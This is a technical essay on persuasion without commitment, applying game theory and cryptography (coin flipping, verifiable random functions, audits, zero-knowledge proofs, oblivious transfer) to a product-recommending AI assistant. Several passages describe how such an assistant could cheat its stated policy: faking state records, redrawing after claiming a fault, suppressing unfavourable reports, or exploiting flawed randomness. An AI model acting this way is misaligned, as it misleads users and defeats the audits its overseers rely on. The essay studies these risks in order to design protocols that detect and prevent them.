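In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, Arieli and Stewart (2026) find that a sender whose experiments are all private can still get the full payoff it would get if it could commit. The result requires that the sender can always run at least one experiment, and that the receiver has a response that the sender likes no better, in any state, than the actions it obtains under its best committed policy. For an assistant that only wants the receiver to accept, declining is such a response.

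Their first example shows how the sender can get the same payoff without commitment. Half of all products are good, and the receiver adopts a product only if it is at least 75% likely to be good. With commitment, the sender's best test would pass every good product and one-third of the bad ones. Without it, suppose the sender can run one test with probability 1/2, two with probability 1/4, three with probability 1/8, and so on. It uses a stricter test that passes a bad product only one time in five, repeats it as often as it can, and shows a pass if it gets one. A bad product then gets at least one pass one-third of the time, as it would with commitment. A receiver who took the pass at face value would think the product 83% likely to be good, but one who allows for hidden failures puts the likelihood at 75% and still adopts. The sender cannot gain by switching to a more lenient test, because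 the receiver would reject any product shown with an unfamiliar test.

Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, find that hidden experiments can prevent a sender from getting the payoff it would get with commitment. In their model, the sender first runs a public experiment, whose outcome the receiver sees, and may then run more in private. They have in mind drug companies, which register some trials in advance but can run others after approval and withhold the results. Even results that must be reported by law are often not reported on time. In a count they cite of 4,209 trials whose results were due to the US regulator within a year, only about 41% met the deadline.

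Their main example has three actions. In the product example, these could be declining, buying a trial unit and placing a full order, worth 0, 2 and 3 to the assistant. The user buys a trial unit if the product is at least one-third likely to be sound and places a full order if it is at least two-thirds likely. If 30% of products are sound, the assistant's best committed policy is to recommend every sound product and 6/7 of the unsound ones. A recommended product is then one-third likely to be sound, so the user buys a trial unit of 90% of products, and the assistant earns 1.8 per product on average.

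Now suppose that half the time the assistant can also run a hidden test that settles whether the product is sound. It would show the result only when the product is sound, and the user would then place a full order. Because half of the sound products would now come with proof, a product recommended without proof would be sound only 20% of the time. The user would decline it, so the original policy would no longer work. Under the formula that Dai and colleagues give for such cases, the assistant can earn at most about 1.58 per product in any equilibrium, compared with 0.9 under full disclosure.

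Dai and colleagues call a belief credible if the sender could not gain by proving any state that the belief still allows. In the three-action example, the belief that a product is one-third likely to be sound is not credible, because proof of soundness would turn a trial purchase into a full order. In the original product example, both beliefs are credible. The user already accepts a recommended product, so the sender gains nothing from proof, and she knows that a product without a recommendation is unsound. In some settings, the sender always prefers higher actions and better states make the receiver more willing to take them. The sender can then get its committed payoff, whatever the receiver believes about the number of hidden experiments, if and only if its best policy produces only credible beliefs. The sender can therefore still get its committed payoff in the product example, as Arieli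 and Stewart also find.

The two papers differ on the three-action example because they assume different things about how the receiver reacts to unexpected evidence. The main result in Arieli and Stewart allows her to believe anything after a disclosure the sender was not supposed to make. If the assistant unexpectedly produces proof that a product is sound, she may still treat it as unsound and decline, which removes the assistant's reason to look for proof. Dai and colleagues require her to rule out any state that is inconsistent with the evidence.

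Arieli and Stewart also consider the case where beliefs must respect the evidence. In that case, they obtain the committed payoff under an additional condition. If the sender's payoff does not depend on the state, this condition is equivalent to the credibility condition in the other paper. The stricter assumption about beliefs seems more realistic when the evidence is conclusive, since a user has little reason to reject a valid proof of soundness. It makes no difference if every available test leaves some doubt about the state, because the evidence then never rules a state out.

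It also matters that the first experiment is public, because the assistant then cannot hide an unfavourable first result and redraw privately. If all experiments are private, even a small chance that the assistant cannot run any prevents it from getting the full committed payoff in the product example. The user has to decline when she sees no result, since otherwise the assistant would hide its failures, so she will sometimes decline a sound product that the assistant could not test. The loss can be small. With a 1% chance of having no test, the assistant can still reach an acceptance rate of 59.4%.

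Dai and colleagues show that hiding results is no longer a problem if the user knows exactly how many extra experiments the assistant can run. The assistant can run that many uninformative experiments and disclose them all, which proves it has hidden nothing. A log with a fixed, publicly known number of entries could likewise prove that no draws were hidden, provided the assistant could not draw outside the log. A large but approximate limit would not help in this way, because the user could not tell a complete record from one with an entry missing.

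Both models assume that the sender does not know the state when it chooses its first experiment. The assistant in the product example already knows the state and can print "recommended" whatever the draw was. The results therefore apply to a record of draws only if the user can verify each entry, and they do not cover everything an informed assistant could do.

What the user can verify also affects how much she learns. *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé 2024) studies a sender that investigates in private and can claim only what its findings allow. If the assistant could prove exactly how likely a product is to be sound, it would choose a test whose favorable result leaves the user believing the chance is 50%. She would then accept 60% of products, and the assistant would get its committed payoff. The user does best when only conclusive good news can be verified. The assistant then has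 to find out for certain that a product is sound before it can persuade her, and she accepts only the 30% that are.

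## Commit-and-reveal protocols for a draw that neither side controls

Even a long record leaves a user unsure about her own report. To check it, she needs evidence that the assistant neither chose the draw nor discarded an earlier one. Blum's *Coin Flipping by Telephone* (1981) solves a similar problem for two people who distrust each other. In the paper's example, Alice and Bob have just divorced, live in different cities, and want to toss a coin over the telephone to decide who gets the car, but Bob does not want to rely on a coin that Alice tosses out of his sight.

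### Blum's coin toss

In the simplest version, Alice and Bob agree on a function that is easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. Alice picks a whole number, applies the function and sends Bob the result. Bob guesses whether her number is odd or even. Alice then sends the number, and Bob applies the function to check that he gets the result she sent earlier. The draw is heads if he guessed right and tails if he didn't. Neither could steer it, because Alice fixed her number before hearing the guess and Bob guessed before seeing the number.

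Some functions are hard to reverse but still reveal whether the starting number was odd. Blum therefore uses a function in which two kinds of starting number lead to the same result. Bob multiplies two large secret primes, each of which leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4, and gives Alice the product n. She picks a number, squares it and sends Bob the remainder after division by n. With n = 3 × 7 = 21, for example, the squares of 2, 5, 16 and 19 all leave remainder 4. The two kinds differ in their Jacobi symbol, a quickly calculated value that is +1 for 5 and 16, and −1 for 2 and 19. If Alice sends 4, Bob can only guess which kind she picked, however much computing power he has.

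To cheat, Alice would need a number of the other kind with the same square. If she started with 2 and found 5, the difference, 3, would be a factor of n. With large primes, finding such a pair would also reveal a factor, so cheating is as hard as factoring n. Blum proposed primes of 80 digits each. Researchers have since factored products of that size, so a modern version would need larger primes.

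If factoring is hard, and a party follows the protocol and does not catch the other cheating, then each coin has exactly a 50% chance of heads, independently of the others. Once Bob guesses, Alice knows the result, but Bob learns nothing about it until she reveals her number. Blum recommends the method for any protocol in which one party must use a secret random number but would gain by choosing it. The assistant in the product example is in Alice's position.

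Cryptographers call this "coin tossing in the well", because it is as if Bob threw a coin into a well that only Alice could look into. A 64-bit draw takes 64 such coins. *Parallel Coin-Tossing and Constant-Round Secure Two-Party Computation* shows that two parties can toss many coins at once in a fixed number of messages, whereas an earlier general method tossed them one after another. The result assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

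### The drawing protocol

For the product example, the developer can combine the same idea with a single secret key that serves many cases.

1. The developer publishes the policy. The assistant recommends every product that it has recorded as sound. It recommends an unsound product if R, a whole number from 0 to 2⁶⁴ − 1, is below the threshold T, which is 3/7 of 2⁶⁴ rounded down.
2. The developer generates a random secret key K and publishes a cryptographic commitment to it.
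3. The assistant assesses a product and publishes its name, a case number i, and a commitment to the state record, which contains the word "sound" or "unsound".
4. An outside value V arrives from the user or from a public randomness beacon.
5. The assistant computes R from K, i and V with a keyed pseudorandom function, and compares R with T if the product is unsound.
6. The assistant sends the report, and the user acts on it.
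7. The developer releases K, or a proof that covers this case alone.

A keyed pseudorandom function is a deterministic function of a secret key and an input. Without the key, nobody can feasibly tell its outputs from random numbers, even after seeing its outputs for other inputs. Dividing R by 2⁶⁴ gives the draw between 0 and 1. The policy uses whole numbers because two computers may round a fraction such as 3/7 differently, but they will agree on whether R is below T. Rounding T down lowers q by less than one part in 10¹⁹, which leaves a recommended product very slightly more than 50% likely to be sound.

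If the function behaves like a random one and the developer cannot predict V, the developer cannot noticeably change the 3/7 chance of a low draw before step 4. The user can choose any V, but she cannot steer the draw either, because without K she cannot tell which values lead to a recommendation. She should supply only one value per product, so that each product still has a single draw.

If the user picks the value, only she has reason to trust the draw. Anyone else might suspect that she and the developer agreed on the value in advance, so a public audit needs a randomness beacon or some other source that both sides trust.

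A simpler variant doesn't use the keyed function. For each case, the developer commits to a random number S, receives V, and takes the remainder of S + V after division by 2⁶⁴. If V is uniform and independent of S, the result is uniform too, even if the developer chose S badly. The developer must make a new commitment for each case, but the variant doesn't depend on how the keyed function behaves under a dishonestly chosen key.

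### Why the order matters

If V arrives before the developer commits to K, the developer can try keys until one gives an unsound product a draw below 3/7. Using one key for many cases makes this search harder but doesn't prevent it. A developer who already knew the outside values for 100 unsound products could try a million keys and would typically find one that leads to about 66 recommendations instead of 43.

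If V arrives before the assistant commits to the state record, the assistant can compute the draw first and record an unsound product as sound only when the draw is 3/7 or higher. It can then recommend every product, and the arithmetic will still be correct. Committing to the record before V arrives makes false records less useful, but it does not prevent them, and only outside evidence can expose them. The assistant has to decide whether to lie before it knows whether a low draw would have led to the recommendation anyway, so each extra sale takes an average of 1.75 false records instead of one.

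If the developer publishes the policy after V arrives, it can choose whether the assistant recommends unsound products when the draw is below 3/7 or when it is at least 4/7. By choosing whichever rule fits the draw, it can get an unsound product recommended for six draws in seven. An assistant that sends its report before V arrives cannot be following the draw. If it recommends an unsound product, the report will conflict with the draw 4/7 of the time.

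Releasing K before the user acts lets her control the draw. As calculated earlier, she then accepts only 17% of products instead of 60%. The developer could safely reorder some of the steps before V arrives. It could commit to the key before it publishes the policy or after it assesses the product, because it still would not know V and so would have no basis for preferring one key to another. This holds only if no keys produce low draws unusually often, and some functions do have such keys.

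Without an outside value, the draws would depend only on the key and the case number. The developer could test keys before committing to one, and even an honestly chosen key would let it calculate every future draw. Suppose it has 1,000 products to assess, 300 of them sound, and can decide their order. About 429 case numbers have draws below 3/7. If the developer assigns all of these to unsound products, the assistant recommends those 429 as well as the 300 sound ones, so only 41% of the recommended products are sound. An auditor who opened every case would still find that the key matched its commitment, the state records were true and each report followed from its draw.

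### When one side stops early

The assistant learns the draw before the user sees the report. If it draws 0.6 for an unsound product, and so can't recommend it, it can claim a technical fault and ask for a new outside value. If the user always agrees, the assistant gets a second draw, which raises its chance of recommending an unsound product from 3/7 (about 43%) to about 67%. Blum noticed the same weakness in his own protocol, where Alice might learn that she has lost and then claim that Bob's guess never arrived. His remedy is a judge who collects the signed messages and forces the parties to finish.

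In *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, Cleve (1986) proved that without a trusted third party, no protocol can fully prevent one party from biasing the draw. Suppose two parties exchange messages over r rounds and each ends with a bit, 0 or 1. If both are honest, their bits agree with probability at least 1/2 + ε. Then one of the parties can cheat so that the other's probability of getting 0 is at least ε/(4r + 1) away from one half. If honest parties always agree, ε is 1/2 and the bound is 1/(8r + 2). Reducing the bias below one in a million would therefore take at least 125,000 rounds.

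The proof uses the bit each party would output if the other stopped sending messages at a given point. Before any messages, these default bits are independent, so they agree no more often than a fixed guess would match one of them. By the end, they agree with probability at least 1/2 + ε, so some of the messages must make agreement more likely. A cheat can follow the protocol up to such a message, calculate its own default bit, and use that bit to decide whether to send the message or quit. Cleve lists 4r + 1 such strategies and shows that their average bias is at least ε/(4r + 1), so at least one of them achieves at least that bias. These strategies take no more computing power than honest participation, so stronger cryptography does not help.

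Cleve also gives a protocol that keeps the bias small. The parties make r separate tosses and take the majority. A party that quits can change the result of at most one toss, and a single toss decides the majority with probability of order 1/√r. Cryptographers have since found protocols with a bias of order 1/r, which is the best the theorem allows.

In the product example, the protocol only has to stop the assistant from making "recommended" more likely, because the assistant always prefers that result. The policy can state that if no report arrives within ten minutes, the result is "not recommended", and that the user never supplies a second value for the same product. The assistant then gains nothing by quitting after a draw of 0.6. Cleve's theorem still applies, since the assistant can make "not recommended" more likely by quitting, but it has no reason to. If it preferred "not recommended"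 for some products, it could get that result by staying silent, and the developer would need a protocol that hides the drawn report from the assistant.

### Verifiable random functions

Releasing K in step 7 exposes every draw that used it, including draws for users who haven't yet decided. The developer could use a new key each day and release it once all of that day's users have acted. *Verifiable Random Functions* (Micali, Rabin and Vadhan, 1999) offers a way to prove one output while keeping the others secret. It addresses the problem that someone without the key cannot tell a true output of a keyed function from an invented one, so the key's owner can announce any value it likes.

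The owner of a verifiable random function has a secret key and publishes a matching public key. For any input, the owner can use the secret key to compute an output and a proof, and anyone can check both against the public key. The function must meet three requirements, except with negligible probability. Correct outputs must have proofs that pass the check. No input may have two different outputs with valid proofs, even if the owner chose the public key dishonestly. Someone who has seen outputs and proofs for inputs of her choice must be unable to distinguish the output for a new input from a random number.

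The construction in the 1999 paper relies on roots that are hard to compute but easy to check. The owner publishes a number r and the product m of two secret primes. Each input has its own public exponent e, a prime larger than m. The owner uses the secret primes to find the number v for which vᵉ leaves the same remainder as r when divided by m. Anyone can check v by raising it to the power e. This choice of e ensures that only one such root exists, even if the owner chose m to deceive. Further steps turn the root into bits that look random.

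*RFC 9381*, a 2023 Internet Research Task Force specification by Goldberg, Reyzin and colleagues, describes two practical versions of a verifiable random function, one based on RSA and the other on elliptic curves. The two versions offer different guarantees if the key's owner is dishonest.

| Guarantee | RSA version | Elliptic-curve version |
|---|---|---|
| One provable output per input, if the key is honest | Yes | Yes |
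| One provable output per input, even if a cheat chose the key | No | Yes, with the curve taken from a trusted source |
| Output looks random to anyone without the secret key or the proof, if the key is honest | Yes | Yes |
| Output looks random even if a cheat chose the key, if the input was unpredictable | No | Yes, if the verifier also validates the key |

In the product example, the developer chooses the key, so the protocol needs the guarantees in the second and fourth rows, which only the elliptic-curve version provides. The fourth guarantee also requires an unpredictable input, which is another reason to include V. Even if each key has only one provable output, a developer that can search through keys can choose one that gives the output it wants.

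The proof also reveals the output, so the developer must withhold the proof until the user has acted. Goldberg and colleagues warn that the proof can reveal the input as well, because anyone who has the proof can test guesses at the input. The input should therefore contain the case number and V, but not the state. If it included "sound" or "unsound", the user could try both and learn the state.

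The 1999 definition guarantees nothing about how the outputs are distributed if the owner chose the key dishonestly. Giunta and Stewart (2024) proposed a stronger property, unbiasability, because the participants in some blockchains generate their own keys and win a leadership lottery by getting low outputs. Carnemolla, Catalano and colleagues found in *On the (Un)biasability of Existing Verifiable Random Functions* that almost none of the known designs that avoid idealized hash functions have the full property. In one family of designs, each binary digit of the input determines whether the function multiplies in another secret factor. A cheat can make these factors successive powers of one number, so that the output depends only on the sum of the positions where the input has a 1. Inputs of 256 digits then produce only about 33,000 possible outputs instead of 2²⁵⁶, and the cheat can look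 for a key that makes unusually many of them low.

Hashing the output together with the input prevents this bias if the hash function behaves like a truly random one. *Unbiasable Verifiable Random Functions from Generic Assumptions* (Brandt, 2025) gives a construction that is unbiasable without that assumption but needs more computation.

Software errors can also undo a mathematical guarantee. NCC Group's *Rigging the Vote* (2023) describes an implementation oversight that breaks uniqueness in the kind of verifiable random function that several blockchains use to select voting committees. An assistant whose software had such a flaw could obtain two provable draws for one product and show only the lower one.

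### Audits by opening

Once users have acted, an auditor can ask the developer to open individual cases. She checks that the openings match the published commitments, recomputes R or verifies its proof, and applies the policy. An honest assistant always passes, so a single mismatch proves that the assistant departed from its policy, although a software fault may be the cause. The frequency tests described earlier cannot prove this, because an honest assistant sometimes has an unusual run of draws. The developer should sign its messages, as Alice and Bob do in Blum's protocol, so that it can't later deny sending a report.

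If a share d of reports deviate and the auditor opens n at random, she finds at least one deviation with probability 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding one, she needs to open 59 reports if d = 5% and 299 if d = 1%. She must choose the cases after the assistant has sent the reports, and in a way that the developer cannot predict, since otherwise the developer could cheat only in cases she won't open. She must also count a refusal to open a case as a mismatch.

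Openings are particularly useful for detecting occasional redrawing. In the earlier example, the auditor needed about 2,500 unsound cases to notice it. Only about 1.7% of all reports in that example differ from what the first draw required, but 174 random openings would catch at least one of them with 95% probability.

Some cheating can go undetected even when an audit comes back clean. If 1% of reports deviate from the policy, 59 openings will reveal no deviation 55% of the time. As before, the developer can allow for occasional cheating by making the policy stricter. Suppose the user wants a recommended product to be at least 50% likely to be sound even if 5% of all reports are improper recommendations of unsound products. The policy can then recommend at most 25 of every 70 unsound products, or about 36%. An honest assistant gets 55% of products accepted, compared with 60% without this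 allowance. If 299 clean openings persuade the user that improper recommendations make up at most 1% of reports, the policy can recommend about 41% of unsound products, and acceptance rises to 59%. More auditing thus lets an honest assistant come closer to its best policy.

### What an opening discloses

Suppose the developer opens the draw for a recommended product but not the state record. As when the user knows the draw in advance, a draw of 3/7 or higher proves the product sound, and a lower one returns her belief to 30%. Of the recommended products, 2/7 have high draws and 5/7 have low ones, so her belief before the opening was the average,

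2/7 × 100% + 5/7 × 30% = 50%.

With a low draw, the auditor can confirm the recommendation without opening the state record, because the recommendation doesn't depend on the recorded state. With a high draw, she has to open the record to check that it contains the word "sound". If the assistant did not recommend a product, the user already knows it is unsound, so she learns nothing new about it when the case is opened.

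The developer has to wait to reveal the draw until the user can no longer change her mind. If she can return products without charge, she will keep those with high draws and return those with low ones. She then keeps 2/7 of the 60% she accepted, or about 17% of all products, the same as if she had known the draw from the start.

Other users may also still be considering the same product. If the assistant uses one draw per product, opening the draw for one user reveals it to the rest. If a product stays on sale for years, the developer might never be able to open its draw safely.

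### Proofs that open nothing

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For the report "recommended", the statement would be that the state is recorded as "sound" or the draw is below the threshold. For "not recommended", it would be that the state is recorded as "unsound" and the draw is at or above the threshold. Both statements also include the claim that the draw came from the committed key, the case number and V. The user learns that the report is correct but not whether the state or the draw was responsible for it.

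Part of Blum's protocol is an example of such a proof. Alice has to know that n is of the right kind, since otherwise Bob might tell the Jacobi symbol of her number from its square. Bob sends her 80 squares. For each one, Alice asks at random for a root with symbol +1 or −1, and Bob supplies it. If n were of the wrong kind, all the roots of a given square would have the same symbol, and Bob could pass only by guessing all 80 requests in advance, a 1 in 2⁸⁰ chance. His answers do not help Alice factor n, because she could have made similar pairs herself by picking numbers and squaring them.

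General methods extend this kind of challenge to any statement that someone with the right secret information could check quickly. In the product example, that information is the key, the state and the random strings used in the commitments. Pass and Wee show in *Black-Box Constructions of Two-Party Protocols from One-Way Functions* that a one-way function and a fixed number of messages are enough to prove any such statement. Their proofs are sound against a prover with limited computing power.

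An exchange of challenges convinces only the person who chose them, because an outsider cannot rule out that the two sides agreed on them beforehand. A written proof that anyone can check is more useful for public audits. Micali and colleagues considered combining a committed seed with written zero-knowledge proofs of a kind that needs a shared random string. A prover who chooses the string may be able to prove false statements, and the proofs may leak the seed if the verifier chooses it. Choosing it jointly takes a further exchange of messages, and they did not want to rely on a trusted third party. A protocol that uses a beacon already relies on such a party, so the beacon could supply the string too. Other proof systems avoid the shared string by deriving the challenges from a hash function.

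The proof covers only the keyed function, the commitments and one comparison, so it is much easier to produce than a proof covering everything a language model did while assessing the product. It does not verify the state record, so it remains valid even if the record is false.

The proof does not reveal the draw, so the assistant can send it with the report, before the user decides. The user still believes that a recommended product is 50% likely to be sound, as the policy intends, and other users can see the proof without learning more. She can also check her own report instead of relying on an auditor's sample. The developer therefore needs no margin for reports that depart from the draw, so the assistant can use the full 3/7 policy and reach 60% acceptance, compared with 55% under an audit of 59 openings.

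## Protocols that hide the drawn report from the sender

A zero-knowledge proof lets the user check the report she receives, but the assistant sees that report first and can decide not to send it, even if the report is correct and the proof is valid. Azar raises this suppression problem for bank stress tests and solves it by hiding the drawn report from the sender until the receiver has it.

In the original product example, the assistant gains nothing by withholding a report, because a user without a report declines anyway. Suppose instead that she buys a trial unit if a product is at least 25% likely to be sound and places a full order if it is at least 75% likely. The developer earns $1 from a trial unit and $10 from a full order. As before, 30% of products are sound, so with no report she buys a trial unit. The assistant's best committed policy is to recommend every sound product and one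 in seven unsound ones. Out of 1,000 products, it recommends 300 sound and 100 unsound ones, and the developer earns $4,000. The user declines the other 600, which are all unsound. If the assistant withholds those 600 reports and she still believes each of those products is 30% likely to be sound, she buys 600 trial units and the developer earns another $600.

### Azar's benchmark

Azar first describes what a trusted mediator would do. The mediator draws the state and tells the sender. It then draws a report with the probabilities that the policy prescribes for that state and gives it to the receiver. The sender gets no information about which report the mediator drew. Azar calls this Receiver-Private Certified Bayesian Persuasion, and a protocol implements it if the two parties can get the same result without a mediator. The protocol has to meet four requirements, each with a negligible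 allowance for error:

- Completeness: if both parties follow the protocol, the receiver gets each report with the probability that the policy prescribes.
- Soundness: a dishonest sender cannot make the receiver accept reports with any other probabilities.
- Selective disclosure: the receiver learns nothing about the state beyond what the report implies.
- Receiver privacy: the sender learns nothing about the report beyond what the state and the policy imply.

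The last requirement does not keep every report secret. If a product is sound, the policy always prescribes "recommended", so the assistant knows what the user will see.

Azar makes the two privacy requirements precise with a simulator, an efficient program that receives only what the mediator would have told one party. It must produce a fake record of that party's side of the exchange. If no feasible test can distinguish the fake record from a real one, the party learned nothing from the real exchange beyond what the mediator would have told it.

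No protocol can force an unwilling sender to take part, so Azar also defines a version in which the sender can publicly refuse. After learning the state, the sender chooses whether to continue. If it refuses, the receiver sees an outcome that differs from every ordinary report. The mediator draws the report only if the sender continues, so a refusal can depend on the state but not on the draw.

The user's response to a refusal determines whether hiding the draw is enough. Suppose she buys a trial unit, which earns the developer $1. If the product is unsound, the assistant can refuse and earn the developer that $1, or continue and earn it $10 with probability 1/7, an average of about $1.43. It therefore continues, whereas an assistant that could see the draw would withhold six in seven of these reports. But if a trial unit earned the developer $2, the assistant would refuse whenever it knew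 that a product was unsound, even with the draw hidden.

### A menu of seven entries

For the 3/7 policy in the original example, the assistant can prepare a menu of seven encrypted entries. If the product is sound, all seven read "recommended". If it is unsound, three read "recommended" and four read "not recommended", in random order. The user opens one entry, and the assistant never learns which. She therefore always sees "recommended" if the product is sound, and sees it with probability 3/7 if it is unsound.

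The random order protects the assistant. If the assistant always put the four negative entries last, the user could learn the state by opening the seventh. The user should also choose her entry at random, because if she always opened the first one, the assistant could learn this and put "recommended" there.

She must also be unable to open a second entry. If she opened two entries and both read "recommended", the product would be 75% likely to be sound. Four such entries would prove it sound, because the menu for an unsound product contains only three. Oblivious transfer is the cryptographic tool for this. The receiver gets one of several messages and learns nothing about the others, and the sender does not learn which one she got.

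The menu comes from research on opinion polls. In 1965 the statistician Stanley Warner proposed that people answering a sensitive question should tell the truth with a known probability and otherwise lie. If everyone tells the truth with probability 3/4 and 40% answer "yes", the true share is (0.40 − 0.25)/0.5 = 30%, yet anyone who answered "yes" can claim that it was a lie. But in an election poll, a supporter who ignores the rule and always tells the truth gives her candidate extra weight. *Cryptographic Randomized Response Techniques* (Ambainis, Jakobsson and Lipmaa, 2004) solves this by having the respondent fill a menu with true and false answers in the required proportions. The interviewer then opens one entry through oblivious transfer.

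The respondent must not learn which answer the interviewer got, because otherwise she could stop the exchange whenever it was a lie. Ambainis and colleagues set this requirement more than twenty years before Azar's work on receiver privacy, which has the same requirement. Azar does not cite their paper. Like Azar, they accept that a respondent can refuse to take part or can fill the menu as if her true answer were the opposite one.

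Their oblivious transfer adapts a method by Naor and Pinkas. It uses powers of a public element g in a large group where nobody can feasibly work out an exponent from the result. To request entry j, the user picks secret random numbers a and b, and sends

A = g^a, B = g^b, C = g^(ab − j + 1).

For each entry i, the assistant picks new random numbers r and s, sends w = g^r · A^s, and encrypts the entry with the key

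v = B^r · (C · g^(i − 1))^s = w^b · g^((i − j)s).

For the entry she requested, i equals j and the last factor is 1, so she can compute the key as w^b. For every other entry, the last factor contains the assistant's random s, which hides the key from her even if she has unlimited computing power. The assistant could work out j only by solving the decisional Diffie–Hellman problem, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. If someone solved it years later, the assistant might learn which entry the user had opened, but she would already have acted.

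The user also needs proof that the assistant filled the menu correctly. In the scheme of Ambainis and colleagues, each encrypted entry is also a cryptographic commitment, so the assistant can prove statements about all the entries without opening them. Adapted to the product example, each entry is 1 for "recommended" or 0 for "not recommended", and the state record t is 0 for "sound" or 1 for "unsound". The assistant gives zero-knowledge proofs that

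1. each of the eight values is 0 or 1, and
2. the sum of the seven entries plus 4t equals 7.

Together these proofs show that the menu contains seven recommendations if t is 0 and three if t is 1, without revealing t. The second proof is not enough alone, because for an unsound product the assistant could use six entries of 1 and one of −3, which also add up to 3, and the user would see "recommended" six times in seven. The commitment to t must also be the one the assistant published as its state record, so that an auditor can later compare it with outside evidence.

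Ambainis and colleagues also describe a more efficient version without oblivious transfer. The respondent commits to the entries and proves that the menu is correct, the interviewer names a position, and the respondent opens that entry. The proportions are still right, but the respondent sees the result and can refuse to open it. They suggest using this version by default and switching to the stronger one if too many exchanges stop early.

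A more precise policy needs a menu with more entries. For example, a rule that recommends 36.5% of unsound products needs 200 entries. For polls, Ambainis and colleagues give a second protocol that combines a random number from each side and needs less communication than a menu of about 16 or more entries. The second protocol would need some adapting for a policy that is random in only one state.

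The menu can also be a set of physical cards or envelopes. Stamm and Jakobsson (2005) turn the polling protocol into a card game to show people without a background in cryptography why it is secure. Moran and Naor, in *Polling with Physical Envelopes*, design polls that use sealed envelopes or scratch-off cards instead of computers. Their practical versions fully protect only one side. In one, a respondent can stop early to bias the result, though the pollster catches her with a fixed probability. In the other, a dishonest pollster can learn the true answer, but the respondent will notice.

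Moran and Naor also have a version that protects both sides, but it takes many rounds, and they use Cleve's result on coin tossing to show that this may be hard to avoid with such cards. Cleve's theorem concerns a coin whose result both parties learn, so it does not rule out the seven-entry menu. With oblivious transfer, only the user learns the result, so the assistant cannot use it to decide whether to quit.

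### Why the benchmark is equivalent to oblivious transfer

Azar's main theorem is that a protocol for random oblivious transfer can be turned into one for the benchmark, and vice versa. In this variant of oblivious transfer, the sender receives two random strings, X₀ and X₁, and the receiver gets a random bit B and the string with that index. The sender learns nothing about B, and the receiver learns nothing about the other string.

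Azar derives random oblivious transfer from the benchmark by choosing a persuasion problem in which the state is a pair of random strings, X₀ and X₁. The policy reports either (0, X₀) or (1, X₁), each with probability 1/2. One run of the protocol gives the sender both strings and the receiver one of them with its index. Receiver privacy prevents the sender from learning the index, and selective disclosure prevents the receiver from learning the other string.

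The opposite direction takes three steps. Azar first converts random oblivious transfer into ordinary oblivious transfer, in which the sender has two messages, M₀ and M₁, and the receiver chooses one. The random strings X₀ and X₁ serve as one-time pads. Adding a pad to a message bit by bit, modulo two, hides the message completely, and adding the same pad again restores it. The receiver, who holds one pad, tells the sender whether its index matches that of the message she wants. If it does, the sender encrypts M₀ with X₀ and M₁ with X₁. If not, the sender swaps the pads. For example, if she holds X₁ and wants M₀, she reports a mismatch, the sender encrypts M₀ with X₁, and she can decrypt it. Her answer does not reveal which message she wants, because the sender does not know which pad she has.

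The second step relies on results from the 1980s by Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson and by Kilian. They showed that two parties can use oblivious transfer to jointly run any efficient program on private inputs, with each party learning only its own output. Cryptographers call this secure two-party computation. In a common method, the parties split each intermediate value into two random-looking shares, one for each party, and use oblivious transfer to multiply the shared values.

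Azar observes that the mediator is an efficient program, so the parties can replace it with a secure computation. If both follow the protocol, their expected payoffs differ only negligibly from those in the standard model with commitment power.

Azar lists ways to build oblivious transfer from the difficulty of factoring, Diffie–Hellman problems or lattice problems, which cryptographers expect to resist quantum computers. All three are assumptions used in public-key cryptography, whereas coin tossing and zero-knowledge proofs need only one-way functions. Hiding the report therefore requires a stronger assumption than checking it.

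The theorem does not show that every policy is this demanding, because its first direction uses a policy designed for the purpose. Ambainis and colleagues mention that Crépeau and Kilian built oblivious transfer from a channel that flips each bit with a known probability. The 3/7 policy resembles such a channel, although it adds noise only when the product is unsound, so hiding its reports is unlikely to be much easier.

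A bigger limit is that the mediator draws the state itself, so its record is always true. A real assistant could record an unsound product as sound and fill the menu with seven recommendations, and every proof would still pass. Azar leaves it to auditors and supervisors to confirm the state, and he does not settle on a particular implementation. The paper is preliminary, and the New York Fed distributed it in May 2026 for discussion and comment.

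### When a missing report can count as the worst one

Azar argues that the report must be hidden from the sender to prevent the sender from changing what the receiver gets. But his definition already requires receiver privacy, so the theorem shows what is needed to hide a report. It leaves open whether a simpler method could make suppression unprofitable.

A simpler way is to number every case in advance and apply the earlier rule that a missing report counts as "not recommended". As long as every missing report can be detected, an assistant that always prefers a recommendation has no reason to withhold a report, even though it sees the draw.

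Users might reach this reading without an announcement. If they judge products with missing reports by the average quality of those products, a sender whose product is better than that average gains by releasing its report. The average then falls, more senders release theirs, and eventually only the worst reports are missing. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) credits Milgrom with showing that every equilibrium leads to full disclosure in this way when a buyer can purchase any fraction of a product. But it finds that some other environments have a full-disclosure equilibrium, one with much more withholding, and equilibria that give every payoff in between.

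Disclosure costs weaken the argument further. In *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), the equilibrium in which silence is given the lowest possible value fails a standard robustness test whenever an equilibrium with partial disclosure exists. A developer's policy should therefore state how missing reports are treated rather than leave users to work it out.

#### Innocent failures

Suppose technical faults destroy 5% of reports at random and users cannot tell a fault from a withheld report. Of 1,000 products, 50 lose their reports to faults, and 15 of those are sound. If users bought trial units of all products with missing reports, an assistant that saw the draws would withhold its 570 unfavourable reports. Only 15 of the 620 products with missing reports, or 2.4%, would then be sound. Users should therefore decline them all, and the developer earns $3,800 from the 380 full orders.

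With hidden draws, the assistant prefers to continue with every product, as calculated earlier, so reports are missing only because of faults. A product without a report is still 30% likely to be sound, so users buy a trial unit, and the developer earns $3,850. Hiding the draws therefore earns the developer $50 more per 1,000 products, and users also gain because they no longer pass up products worth trying. The developer could instead forfeit slightly more than $1 for every missing report, an enforceable payment of the kind Geffner studies. This would also stop the assistant from withholding reports, but the forfeits would use up the income from the 50 trial units.

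How much innocent failure a sender can tolerate depends on its policy. Arieli and Stewart consider a sender who sometimes has no evidence to show and whose payoff depends only on the receiver's action. It can still get its committed payoff if and only if the chance of having no evidence is no greater than a certain limit. In each state, the best policy has some probability of leading to the sender's least preferred action among those the policy uses. The limit is the smallest of these probabilities.

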